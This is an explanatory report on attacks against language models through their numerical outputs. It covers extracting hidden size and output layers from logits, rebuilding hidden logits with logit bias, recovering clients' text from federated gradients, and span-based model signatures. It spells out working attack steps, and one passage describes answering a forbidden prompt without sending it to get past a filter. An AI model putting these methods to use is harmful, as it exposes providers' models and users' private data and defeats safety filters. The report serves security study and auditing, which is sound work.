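# Attacks on language models that use gradients, logits and other numerical outputs

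## Numerical outputs of language models and what they carry

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Most users see only text, but the program computes with arrays of numbers, and some of those arrays leave the machine that computes them. A company may sell access to a model's probabilities along with its answers. Hospitals that jointly train a model may send out numbers computed from their patients' records without sending the records themselves. A search service may store a list of numbers for every document and search those lists.

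Outsiders can often use the numerical values a model gives out to infer information that its owners meant to keep private. An attack that does this is called a feature attack, while a text-only attack uses only the text a model returns. Following one prompt through a model, and then one step of training, helps show what the numbers add.

### From a prompt to the next token

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the vocabulary size as about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 32,000 for Meta's early LLaMA models. Each token is represented by a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called an embedding. A vector that represents a whole text is also called an embedding.

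The model's layers transform these vectors in sequence. The vector at a given position and layer is called the hidden state. Attention mixes information between positions, so the hidden state at the end of the prompt can depend on every token before it. The number of entries in a hidden state is the hidden dimension, h. In the LLaMA models, h ranged from 4,096 to 8,192, far smaller than the vocabulary.

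To predict the next token, the model takes the last hidden state, x, and multiplies it by the output layer, a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns. The result z = Wx holds one raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The natural logarithms of these, the logprobs, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between the logprobs equal the gaps between the logits. Softmax loses only a constant added to every logit, so a complete list of logprobs is nearly as useful to an attacker as a complete list of logits.

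The software then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Some interfaces let the caller influence this choice with a logit bias, a number added to the logit of a token the caller specifies before the software picks. The reader sees one token per step, but not the 100,000 or so numbers behind it unless the interface returns some of them.

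### Rank and span

W has many more rows than columns, which ties the logits to one another. Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden state (1, 0) gives the logits (1, 0, 1, 2), which is the left column of W. The hidden state (0, 1) gives the right column, (0, 1, 1, −1). The hidden state (1, 1) gives (1, 1, 2, 1), which is the sum of the first two logit vectors, so an observer learns nothing new about W from it.

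Every other hidden state (a, b) also gives a times the left column plus b times the right. The set of all such combinations is the span of the columns, which here is a plane in four-dimensional space. The number of independent columns is the rank, here 2. Most lists of four numbers lie off the plane. For instance, no hidden state can produce the logits (1, 0, 0, 0), because the third logit always equals the sum of the first two.

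The same holds for full-size models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, prove that a model's logits always lie in a subspace with at most as many dimensions as the hidden state, and that the restriction carries over to the probabilities. With 100,000 tokens and a hidden state of h = 4,096 dimensions, a logit vector has 100,000 entries, but only 4,096 of them can vary independently. Someone who collects enough logit vectors can learn h by counting how many are linearly independent, which is the first step in extracting the output layer. The restriction also helps attackers who are trying to recover the prompt. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use it to compress full probability distributions losslessly with a linear map, so that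 they can use the outputs of many generation steps at once.

### One training step

During training the model makes the same prediction, but the next token is already known. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was, usually as minus the logprob of the correct token. If the correct token in the three-token example is the middle one, the loss is 1.41. The gradient is an array with one entry for each parameter, and each entry shows how the loss changes as that parameter changes. Training moves every parameter a small step against its gradient.

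For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix M, the gradient has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial M} = \sum_i \delta_i\, x_i^{\top}$$

Here x_i is the vector that enters the layer at token i, and δ_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. Each token adds a column multiplied by a row, which is a matrix of rank 1, so a batch of n tokens gives a gradient of rank at most n. If n is less than h, the gradient spans only part of the available space, and an attacker can rule out tokens whose vectors fall outside that span.

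In federated learning the participants, called clients, keep their texts and send only gradients or model updates to a server. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, describe a round with c clients in two steps. The server first averages the clients' gradients:

$$G_t = \frac{G_t^{(1)} + G_t^{(2)} + \dots + G_t^{(c)}}{c}$$

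It then moves the parameters a small step against that average:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, G_t$$

Here θ_t stands for the model's parameters in round t, η for the step size and G_t^(j) for the gradient of client j. After the step, the server sends the new parameters to all clients.

The broadcasts already give a good deal away. A client that holds the parameters from two successive rounds can subtract one set from the other and divide by η to get the average gradient G_t. It also knows its own contribution, G_t^(own), and can take that out:

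$$R_t = \frac{c\,G_t - G_t^{(\text{own})}}{c-1}$$

What remains is the average gradient of all the other clients. With only two clients, it is exactly the other one's gradient.

### What attackers look for

Attackers use these arrays to reach four kinds of secret:

- The model's parameters. Providers often withhold even a model's size. Carlini and colleagues quote OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which gives no details of architecture, hardware or training data, and note that companies usually cite competition and safety as reasons.
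- The prompt or the user's input. This includes the system prompt, the instructions that the developer of an application places ahead of the user's message and often wants to keep hidden. Reconstructing a hidden prompt from a model's outputs is called prompt inversion.
- The training text. When an attacker reconstructs it from a gradient, researchers speak of gradient inversion.
- Membership, meaning whether a given text was in the training data. The answer is a single yes or no, but it can still do harm. Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, give the example of a model trained on health records, where a yes can reveal something about a patient.

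### Who receives which numbers

Which of these secrets is worth attacking depends on what the attacker already holds.

| Observer | Numbers within reach | What is left to find |
|---|---|---|
| API customer | A few logprobs per token, if the provider offers them | Parameters, system prompt, training text, membership |
| Host that runs the weights | Every hidden state, logit, loss and gradient it cares to compute | Training text and membership; in split systems, the user's prompt |
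| Federated server | Each client's gradient, or only the sum | The clients' training text |
| Another client | The average gradient of the others | The other clients' training text |
| Holder of stored embeddings | One vector per text or passage | The text behind the vector |

An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software query a model on the provider's machines. What it exposes varies by provider and model. According to the reference page *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's API can return logprobs for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position and lets customers set a logit bias between −100 and 100. If the token in the reply was not among the top 20, the API returns the placeholder −9999.0 instead of that token's logprob. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) gives the limit in December 2023 as five tokens per position.

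Despite the higher limit, access to logprobs has not necessarily widened overall. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, that model allows them only when reasoning effort is set to "none", and requesting them from the older GPT-5 raises an error. A post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that neither model returns logprobs, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. One developer's complaint is weak evidence of a Google policy, but customers of recent reasoning models may well receive only text.

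OpenAI's chat interface returns logprobs for the tokens of the reply but not for those of the prompt. Researchers sometimes assume that attackers have more access than this. Smith and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know a model's parameters and gradients, from black-box attackers, who see only its outputs, but they let the black-box attacker obtain or estimate probabilities for any text, and therefore its loss.

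Anyone who hosts a model or downloads one with open weights has white-box access. A host normally sees the prompts as well, except in distributed inference, where a chain of machines each run part of the work. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers a malicious participant at the end of the chain who sees one output and tries to recover the prompt that led to it.

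Smith and colleagues also count federated learning as a white-box setting, because the server and every client have access to the parameters. The attacker is usually honest-but-curious, meaning it follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. *SOMP* (2026), which presents an attack of this type, traces the threat to early work in which a server reconstructed private training data directly from the gradients clients shared. If the server uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, it receives only the sum of the clients' updates, which puts it in roughly the position of a curious client.

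An attacker can obtain stored embeddings without any access to the model's training or its replies. *Privacy in Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes vector databases, which hold embeddings so that software can search texts by meaning. A thief who copies such a database gets the embeddings even if the documents are stored elsewhere.

Researchers have not settled on terms for these attacks. In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) call a membership attack "output-based" if it relies on likelihoods or confidence scores, and "feature-based" if it uses internal states such as gradients and hidden representations. Li and colleagues classify attacks that use embeddings and gradients as attacks with extra information. In the broad sense, feature attacks include those that use logprobs as well as those that use internal states. This sense suits a comparison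 with text-only attacks because the reader of a reply sees neither logprobs nor internal states. Timing and packet sizes can also reveal information about a conversation, but they are outside the scope of this report because they are side channels, which Du, Li and colleagues (2025) treat as a separate class of threat in *Beyond Data Privacy*.

### How much an aggregate can hide

A logit vector condenses a whole prompt into one array, in which no entry comes from any single word of the prompt. A gradient is a sum of contributions from the tokens of a sentence, the sentences of a batch and, in federated learning, the clients of a round.

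Adding up gradients protects individual texts less well than averaging a company's salaries protects individual salaries, because an average salary is a single number, while a gradient has a separate entry for each of the model's parameters. Many models keep a separate table of input embeddings with one row per token. If no client used a token as input, its row of the gradient is zero. Shrikanth and colleagues can therefore list the tokens in the other clients' texts by finding the nonzero rows, however many sentences went into the sum.

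Attackers also benefit from knowing the model and from text being discrete. They can compute the gradient that a suspected sentence would have produced and check whether the sum contains it. Shrikanth and colleagues used this kind of check in an attack designed for one family of architectures. They recovered up to 80.2% of the other clients' sentences word for word, from gradients averaged over as many as four times more tokens than the hidden dimension, and every sentence they reported was genuine.

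Even at that scale, averaging hid some information. The earlier attacks in their comparison recovered no sentence exactly, and the average alone does not show which client wrote what. But *TIGER* (2026), which presents another attack on gradients, warns that failed attacks may lead people to underestimate the real risk, and the result Shrikanth and colleagues reported a few months later supports this warning.

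*Language Model Inversion* (2023) provides the corresponding evidence for logits. It found that next-token probabilities contain a surprising amount of information about the preceding text. For example, a model may open with "Hello" under two different system prompts but assign different probabilities to "refund" as the first word, a difference that appears in the logprobs but not in the text.

One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 independent 16-bit coordinates could carry up to 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,900 tokens at that maximum. These figures are upper limits, not measurements of leakage. Real text carries well under 16.6 bits per token because much of it is predictable, and the coordinates of a real hidden state are not independent.

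Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give an idea of how far practice can fall short. They bound the number of tokens L that a vector can encode by

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

where d is the number of coordinates, b the bits per coordinate and |V| the size of the vocabulary. For 2,048 coordinates at 16 bits and a vocabulary of 128,256, the bound is about 1,931 tokens. They then froze a model with vectors of that size, Llama-3.2-1B, and adjusted a single input vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. The longest passages from books that the model reproduced with at least 99% of tokens correct had 512 tokens. With random words, where the model could not help by guessing, the figure was 316. This was also a favourable case, since the researchers tuned the vector for the sole purpose of storing a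 text. Nobody tunes a hidden state or a logit vector to store the prompt, so these experiments do not show how much of a prompt an attacker could get back from one.

An API customer gets much less than a full vector. Twenty logprobs at 16 bits each come to 320 bits, and the identities of the twenty tokens add at most 332 more. The total is still about 40 times the maximum of 16.6 bits that someone who sees only the text gets from the single token at the same position. But a text reply of 1,000 tokens could carry up to 16,600 bits, and *Language Model Inversion* found that even text-only access reveals something about the prompt.

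## Finding a model's size and output layer from its logits

A single logit vector mostly reflects its prompt, but a few thousand from different prompts reveal information about the model, because the same output layer W produced them all. Carlini and colleagues used this to measure the hidden dimension of five commercial models and to copy the output layers of two. They first worked out the attack for a hypothetical interface that returns the logit of every token in the vocabulary. No production model they knew of offered that, but OpenAI and Google customers could at the time rebuild the full vector by combining logprobs with logit bias, so attacks that need full logits also worked on those services, at a higher price.

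### Counting the dimensions

The attacker sends n random prompts, where n is safely larger than any plausible h, and stacks the resulting logit vectors side by side in a matrix Q. Each column is W times a hidden state, so

$$Q = WH$$

where H has h rows and holds the n hidden states as its columns. The rank of Q cannot exceed h. It equals h if W has full rank and the prompts vary enough for their hidden states to span every direction, which Carlini and colleagues found to be true of all the larger models they tried.

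With exact arithmetic, an attacker could find h by counting independent logit vectors. But models often compute with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and rounding errors push each logit vector slightly off the span, so every new vector looks independent. Attackers therefore use singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors extends along each of several perpendicular directions. The toy model of the previous section gave the logit vectors (1, 0, 1, 2), (0, 1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 2, 1). Their singular values are 3.41, 2.10 and 0. Two of these are nonzero, so h = 2. Rounding errors might turn the 0 into 0.001, but that is still about two thousand times smaller than 2.10. The attacker sorts the singular values from largest to smallest, finds the largest ratio between one and the next, and takes h to be the number of values before that drop.

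Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, is a full-size example. With 1,024 or 1,536 prompts, every singular value is substantial, because the matrix has fewer columns than the hidden dimension and each column adds a new direction. With 2,560 or 3,072 prompts, the values drop sharply at about the 2,048th, and further prompts only add values near zero. The largest gap comes after the 2,047th value, one less than the hidden dimension. In their post on the attack, Carlini and colleagues attribute the missing dimension to the type of normalisation the model uses.

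Normalisation rescales a hidden state to a standard length just before the output layer, and nearly all models use either RMSNorm or LayerNorm. RMSNorm only rescales. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries from each entry, which confines the hidden states to h − 1 dimensions, and then usually adds a fixed vector that restores the lost dimension. Besides finding the width, an attacker can use the singular values to tell which method a model uses. Subtracting the average logit vector from every column of Q cancels the fixed vector, so the count of large singular values falls by one under LayerNorm and stays the same under RMSNorm. This test gave the right answer for GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models, and it also showed that OpenAI's ada and babbage used LayerNorm.

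### From the span to the output layer

The calculation that produces the singular values also produces most of W. It is called a singular value decomposition, and it writes Q as a product of three matrices:

$$Q = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of U are the perpendicular directions, Σ holds the singular values on its diagonal, and V records how the columns of Q combine. The attacker keeps the first h singular values, discards the rest as noise, and multiplies both sides by V:

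$$U\Sigma = QV = W(HV) = WG$$

H has h rows and V has h columns, so G = HV is an h by h matrix. The attacker can compute UΣ from the logits alone, which gives W multiplied by the unknown matrix G.

This leaves only G unknown. In LLaMA 7B, G has about 16.8 million entries, while W has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million entries. Anyone who later learned G could work out every entry of W.

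No number of queries will reveal G completely, however. Suppose someone takes the toy model, doubles the first entry of every hidden state and halves the first column of W. The logits stay exactly the same. The general version uses any invertible matrix S:

$$(WS^{-1})(Sx) = Wx$$

The rest of the model can be made to produce Sx instead of x by multiplying each layer's output weights by S and its input weights by the inverse of S. The model then does the same computation in different coordinates. Two models with different output layers can therefore give identical outputs for every prompt, and an outsider cannot tell which one is on the server.

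Normalisation narrows the choice, since a model that rescales its hidden states to a fixed length would behave differently if S stretched them. Only rotations and reflections leave its behaviour unchanged. Carlini and colleagues show that this leaves about h²/2 numbers undetermined instead of h², and that under some formal assumptions nobody can do better. Their efficient algorithm, however, still leaves h² undetermined. They suggest that the low precision of stored weights might help. Providers usually store weights in only 4 or 8 bits, and only one of the candidates WG should have all its entries on such a coarse grid. Finding it is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case, although particular cases may be easier.

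*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021), the forerunner of this attack, avoided the problem of G because the attacker already knew the hidden states. It targeted text classifiers that consisted of a public encoder, such as Google's BERT, and one private layer on top. The attacker runs the public encoder on any text to get the vector that enters the private layer, gets the classifier's logprobs for the same text, and solves a system of linear equations for the private layer's weights. The attack depends on knowing the encoder. The classifiers had only two or three possible answers, so their outputs alone would not have revealed the hidden dimension.

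When the owner had left the encoder unchanged, 1,536 queries were enough to copy a classifier built on the 768-dimensional BERT-base, and the copy agreed with the original on every input. When the owner had retrained the encoder too, the attacker's vectors were only approximately right. On a task of sorting sentences into positive and negative, agreement was then about 10% lower than for a copy trained on the classifier's answers, but the algebraic attack used 1,821 queries and the training attack used 67,349. The algebraic attack did poorly on a harder task with three possible answers. Carlini and colleagues' attack needs no public encoder, but as a result it leaves G unknown.

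### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues tested their method on six models with public weights. To score a recovered output layer, they found the G that brought it closest to the true W and measured the remaining root-mean-square difference.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered dimension | Remaining error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
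| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

For comparison, a randomly initialised output layer differs from the true one by about 2 × 10⁻², which is 30 to 670 times the errors in the table.

The attack measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be slightly fewer than its designers gave it. This explains the apparent failure on GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions. When the researchers ran 10,000 prompts through the model and examined its hidden states directly, they found only 757 distinct directions at the model's default precision. At 64-bit precision they found all 768, but the weakest dozen or so were far smaller than the others.

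When the researchers compressed the weights of LLaMA 7B to 8 bits and then to 4, they recovered the same hidden dimension from the same number of queries each time.

### OpenAI's models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then attacked five models that the company was selling on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that they had found the correct hidden dimension for all five.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it (US dollars) | Cost of the output layer (US dollars) |
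|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

In "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", finding the sizes and recovering the output layers of ada and babbage cost about 19 dollars in total. After alignment, the recovered layers differed from the real ones by 5 × 10⁻⁴ for ada and 7 × 10⁻⁴ for babbage, similar to the result for GPT-2. For the other three models, the researchers measured only the size and did not extract the weights, to keep them secure. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the sizes of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models. They deleted the data afterwards.

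All of these models are outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set 4 January 2024 as the shutdown date for ada and babbage. A post on the company's developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, lists 28 September 2026 for the other three. The prices are outdated too, because OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack.

Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness at about the same time. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 full next-token distributions from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They still guessed that the true hidden dimension was 4,096. They reasoned that corrupted outputs can only add dimensions, so 504 of them would make a model of size 4,096 look like one of size 4,600, and that designers usually choose powers of two.

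The point about corrupted outputs is sound, but the one about powers of two is weak, because two of the original LLaMA models have hidden dimensions of 5,120 and 6,656, and OpenAI's babbage-002 has 1,536. Since the confirmed gpt-3.5-turbo figures remain secret, 4,096 is a plausible guess and about 4,650 is a safer upper limit. Finlayson and colleagues also estimated that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, which is typical of models with a hidden dimension of 4,096. They added that the total number of parameters could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

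### The span as a signature

Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in auditing providers than in stealing models. Models with different output layers have different spans, and two spans of a few thousand dimensions each overlap very little in a space of 100,000 dimensions, so the span can serve as a model's signature. An auditor can test whether a logit vector came from a certain model without knowing the prompt. The auditor finds the linear combination of the model's known outputs that is closest to the vector and measures the difference between the two. If the difference is practically zero, the vector lies in the model's span.

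The researchers tried this on a logit vector from a checkpoint of Pythia 70M saved partway through training. The vector fitted the span of that checkpoint, but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it or any of the other models they compared.

A customer can use the same test to detect a silent update by recording the span of a model's logits today and measuring it again next month. If the logits have changed but still lie in the old span, the output layer is the same, and the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only other parts of the model. If the span has moved, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. A shift of only a few dimensions would suggest LoRA, which retrains a model with little compute by adding a low-rank matrix to the existing weights, though Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient test for this to later work. These diagnoses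 follow from the algebra, and the experiment with Pythia supports the idea behind them, but the researchers did not test them on a provider's real updates.

An auditor could also catch a company that resells an open model in breach of its licence, even if the company hides the model behind a secret prompt. A match is strong evidence, but the company can avoid one by retraining the model slightly, so a mismatch proves little.

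The span also shows which tokens can never have the highest logit. In the toy model, the first token's logit is always the average of the second and fourth tokens' logits, so it can never be the highest of the four. Someone who knows the span of a real model can look for tokens with the same limitation and use them to provoke unexpected behaviour.

### Signatures that are hard to forge

Anyone who has extracted the span can make up new vectors inside it that pass the test. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, propose a stricter test that uses the normalisation step. If every hidden state has the same length, they all lie on a sphere. The output layer stretches and rotates this sphere, so the logits lie on the surface of an ellipse in many dimensions. In the toy model, a normalised hidden state (1, 0) gives the logits (1, 0, 1,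 2). The vector (2, 0, 2, 4) lies in the same span, but no hidden state of length 1 can produce it.

The researchers generated outputs from four open models (Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT oss) and moved each output into the spans of the other models to forge the simpler signature. The ellipse test still identified the true source every time. The outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other, and the test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint before it.

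To forge this signature by any known method, an attacker must first find the ellipse. An ellipse in h dimensions has h(h + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation. For h = 4,096, the attacker needs about 8.4 million outputs, compared with the 4,096 or so that reveal the span. At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a hypothetical model with h = 8,192 at the price of GPT-4 Turbo. The attacker must then fit the ellipse to the outputs, which takes time proportional to h⁶, so doubling the hidden dimension multiplies the time by 64. The researchers timed the fitting in up to 256 dimensions and extrapolated to thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn that this figure is only meant to give an intuition.

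Calculating the ellipse would also let an attacker recover more of W. It narrows the unknown matrix G to a rotation or reflection, which is the theoretical limit. Carlini and colleagues described this step in 2024 but did not know how to solve the equations efficiently for models with h above 750. Finlayson and colleagues accurately recovered an ellipse from a model with 1 million parameters and h = 64. For large models, the difficulty of this calculation protects the signature from forgery and also keeps attackers from recovering the last obtainable part of the output layer.

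It is uncertain how long this protection will last, because it depends on no one finding a faster method, and Finlayson and colleagues do not rule one out. Even with today's methods, the difficulty grows only polynomially with h, whereas good cryptography gets exponentially harder to break as keys get longer. They propose that a provider could give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could settle disputes over whether the provider's model had produced a harmful output. But a provider can erase the signature by modifying its outputs, and someone can fake an output by splicing together genuine logprob vectors saved from different conversations. The scheme also needs logprobs, which few providers still offer.

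### Beyond the last layer

The attack can't recover the layers before W, because it relies on the last step being linear and those layers are nonlinear. Carlini and colleagues say that a single nonlinear step is enough to stop the attack, and that it probably can't be extended directly to the whole model.

Researchers have since studied the rest of the model through its logits over whole stretches of text. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) arrange a model's logits in a much larger matrix. Each row stands for a history, which is any text the model might have read so far. Each column stands for a future, which is a possible continuation, paired with one candidate for the token after it. If the history is "The capital of France is" and the future is "Paris. The capital of Italy is", the entry for "Rome" is the logit the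 model gives to "Rome" after reading both, minus the average logit at that point.

If this matrix had rank r for every choice of histories and futures, the model's logits after any history would be a weighted sum of its logits after r reference histories, with the same weights whatever came next. The model could then summarise everything it had read in r numbers and update them by a linear rule with each new token.

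The size of the output layer does not guarantee this. W limits the columns for a single future to rank at most h, but 10,000 futures supply 10,000 such blocks of columns, and W does not make the blocks depend on one another.

Golowich and colleagues tested five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from sources such as Wikipedia, and kept the 50 likeliest next tokens for each future to make the matrix manageable. The singular values did not drop suddenly as they do for W. They declined gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to

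$$i^{-\alpha}$$

where α was slightly above 1/2 for most of the matrices, for example 0.536 for OLMo 7B. The value 1/2 is a threshold. Above it, a fixed rank achieves a given relative accuracy however large the matrix grows, while below it the rank must grow in proportion to the matrix. A model that had not yet been trained came out at 0.374, so training creates the structure. Nobody can compute the matrix for all possible texts, but the exponent hardly changed when the researchers went from smaller matrices to larger ones. That is decent evidence for approximately low rank, although 0.536 is not far above the threshold.

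They also used the structure to generate text. For each of 50 target prompts, they found weights that expressed the prompt as a combination of other histories, then produced a continuation by adding up the model's logits for those histories alone. This worked fairly well even when the histories were scrambled nonsense. The results were closer to the model's real predictions than several baselines were, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model. An attacker might use this method to get an answer to a forbidden prompt without ever sending it, and so get past a filter. But the researchers had to query the model on the target prompt itself to find the weights. They suggest that a second model could supply the weights instead, but did not test this.

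### Learning a whole model from queries

The same researchers proved that if r reference histories describe a model, a thief can in principle find them by querying it. Their first paper covers models whose logit rank is exactly r. Real models have only approximately low rank, and Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extended the result to that case six weeks later in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*. Their algorithm sends texts to the model, receives the full logits for the next token, and builds a program that generates text with nearly the same probabilities. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the texts.

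The algorithm keeps a set of reference histories and a short list of test futures, since nobody could check them all. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It samples histories from the model and picks a few that can stand in for the others on the current list of futures.
2. It samples fresh texts and predicts the logits at each step as a weighted sum over the reference histories. It solves for the weights at all steps together, because errors could grow exponentially if it passed them on from one step to the next.
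3. It compares the predictions with the model's real logits. If they disagree on some future, it adds that future to the list and starts again.

Each added future exposes a direction that the list had missed. There are only r directions, so the algorithm cannot add many more than r futures at any position in the text.

Golowich and colleagues point out that even a model of logit rank 2 can encode the noisy parity problem, in which a learner must work out which bits of a string determine a yes-or-no answer when some of the answers are wrong. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem from random examples. If they are right, an attacker who only collects text samples could not efficiently copy some low-rank models that an attacker with access to logits could. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary language models may well be easier to learn from text.

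The theorem does not provide a method for copying a frontier model, for several reasons. The first is that it assumes a rank-r matrix can match the model's logits with an average error of at most 1/r^C, where C is a sufficiently large constant. When Golowich and colleagues measured the error for OLMo 2 1B on texts of 1 to 20 tokens, it fell only as about 1/r^0.1. Ignoring constant factors, even C = 1 would require the error at rank 1,000 to be a thousandth of the error at rank 1, but at the measured rate it would be about half. The researchers acknowledge this gap and describe the result as a starting point.

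The algorithm also requires the logits of every token after any chosen text, and no major provider supplies those directly. A polynomial algorithm can also be impractical. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens and the texts may be thousands of tokens long, and raising such numbers to even a modest power gives more queries than anyone could make.

In the only demonstration, Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a small model with about 8 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable sentences that soon stopped making sense, such as one about an upset baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper". The thief would also get only a program that imitates the model's behaviour, not its weights.

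### What one layer is worth to a thief

One objection to the original attack is that an output layer cannot generate anything without the layers that compute the hidden states. The output layer makes up about 2% of the parameters in LLaMA 7B and about 0.4% in LLaMA 65B. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the hidden dimension would not help a competitor improve its own model, and they see no need for providers to change their interfaces. Distillation, which trains a new model on the old one's outputs, is a better option for a thief who wants a model's abilities.

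Carlini and colleagues concede most of this. They see no immediate practical consequences and leave open whether such attacks are any more dangerous than distillation. They reply that the stolen layer reveals the model's width, which usually correlates with its total size, and that it could make other attacks easier. They also consider it important that anyone could extract exact parameters from a production model at all. Earlier attacks of comparable precision worked only on small networks and under unrealistic assumptions. The researchers say in their post that they too had dismissed model extraction as impractical.

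The objection about theft has held up well. The theorems on logit rank come closest to a way of getting past the last layer, but they are far from a working attack. The prediction that the layer would help other attacks has more support, since Nazir and colleagues later used the low rank of the logits to compress whole distributions for prompt inversion. A model's size can also be commercially sensitive even if it doesn't help anyone build a rival. OpenAI let the researchers publish the sizes of three older models but asked them to withhold the two gpt-3.5-turbo figures, so it presumably thought that even a single number was worth protecting.

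## Rebuilding logits that an interface hides

To measure a model's hidden dimension h, an attacker needs the logits of more than h tokens for each prompt, usually several thousand. In early 2024, OpenAI's customers could see only five logprobs per position. This limit did little to protect the other logits, because customers could choose which five tokens they saw by setting a logit bias. Carlini and colleagues note that a request could include biases for up to 300 tokens.

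### Comparing each token with a reference

Interfaces return logprobs, not logits. A token's logprob is its logit minus a normalising term N, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. If an interface returned the five highest logits, an attacker could add a large bias B to any five tokens to push them to the top, then subtract B from the returned values. With logprobs, subtracting B isn't enough, because the bias also changes N by an amount the attacker doesn't know.

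Carlini and colleagues cancel N by keeping a second token in view. They leave the most likely token, R, unbiased as a reference and add B to another token, i. The interface then returns two logprobs:

$$y_i = z_i + B - N, \qquad y_R = z_R - N$$

Both contain the same N, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B$$

The paper prints B with a minus sign here, but the algebra gives a plus, as does the equivalent formula that Finlayson and colleagues derived independently.

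For the three-token model with logits 2, 1 and 0, an interface that shows only the top two logprobs hides the third token. A bias of 5 raises that token's logit from 0 to 5, and the interface then returns −0.066 for the third token and −3.066 for the first. The first logprob minus the third is −3, and adding the bias gives 2, the true gap between their logits.

When an interface returns five logprobs per query, one is for the reference token and the other four are for new tokens. The attack therefore needs a quarter of a query per logit, or 25,000 queries for a vocabulary of 100,000.

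Attackers often don't need logits for the whole vocabulary. They can find the hidden dimension h from the logits of slightly more than h tokens. Once they know the span of a model's logits, h logits from a new prompt determine all the others. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this reduces the number of queries per logit vector from 20,000 to about 800. An attacker can also collect logits for several prompts in one request by giving one token the largest bias, so that the model keeps repeating it, and giving four others a smaller bias that keeps them in the top five. Each repetition makes the text one token longer, so it acts as a new prompt.

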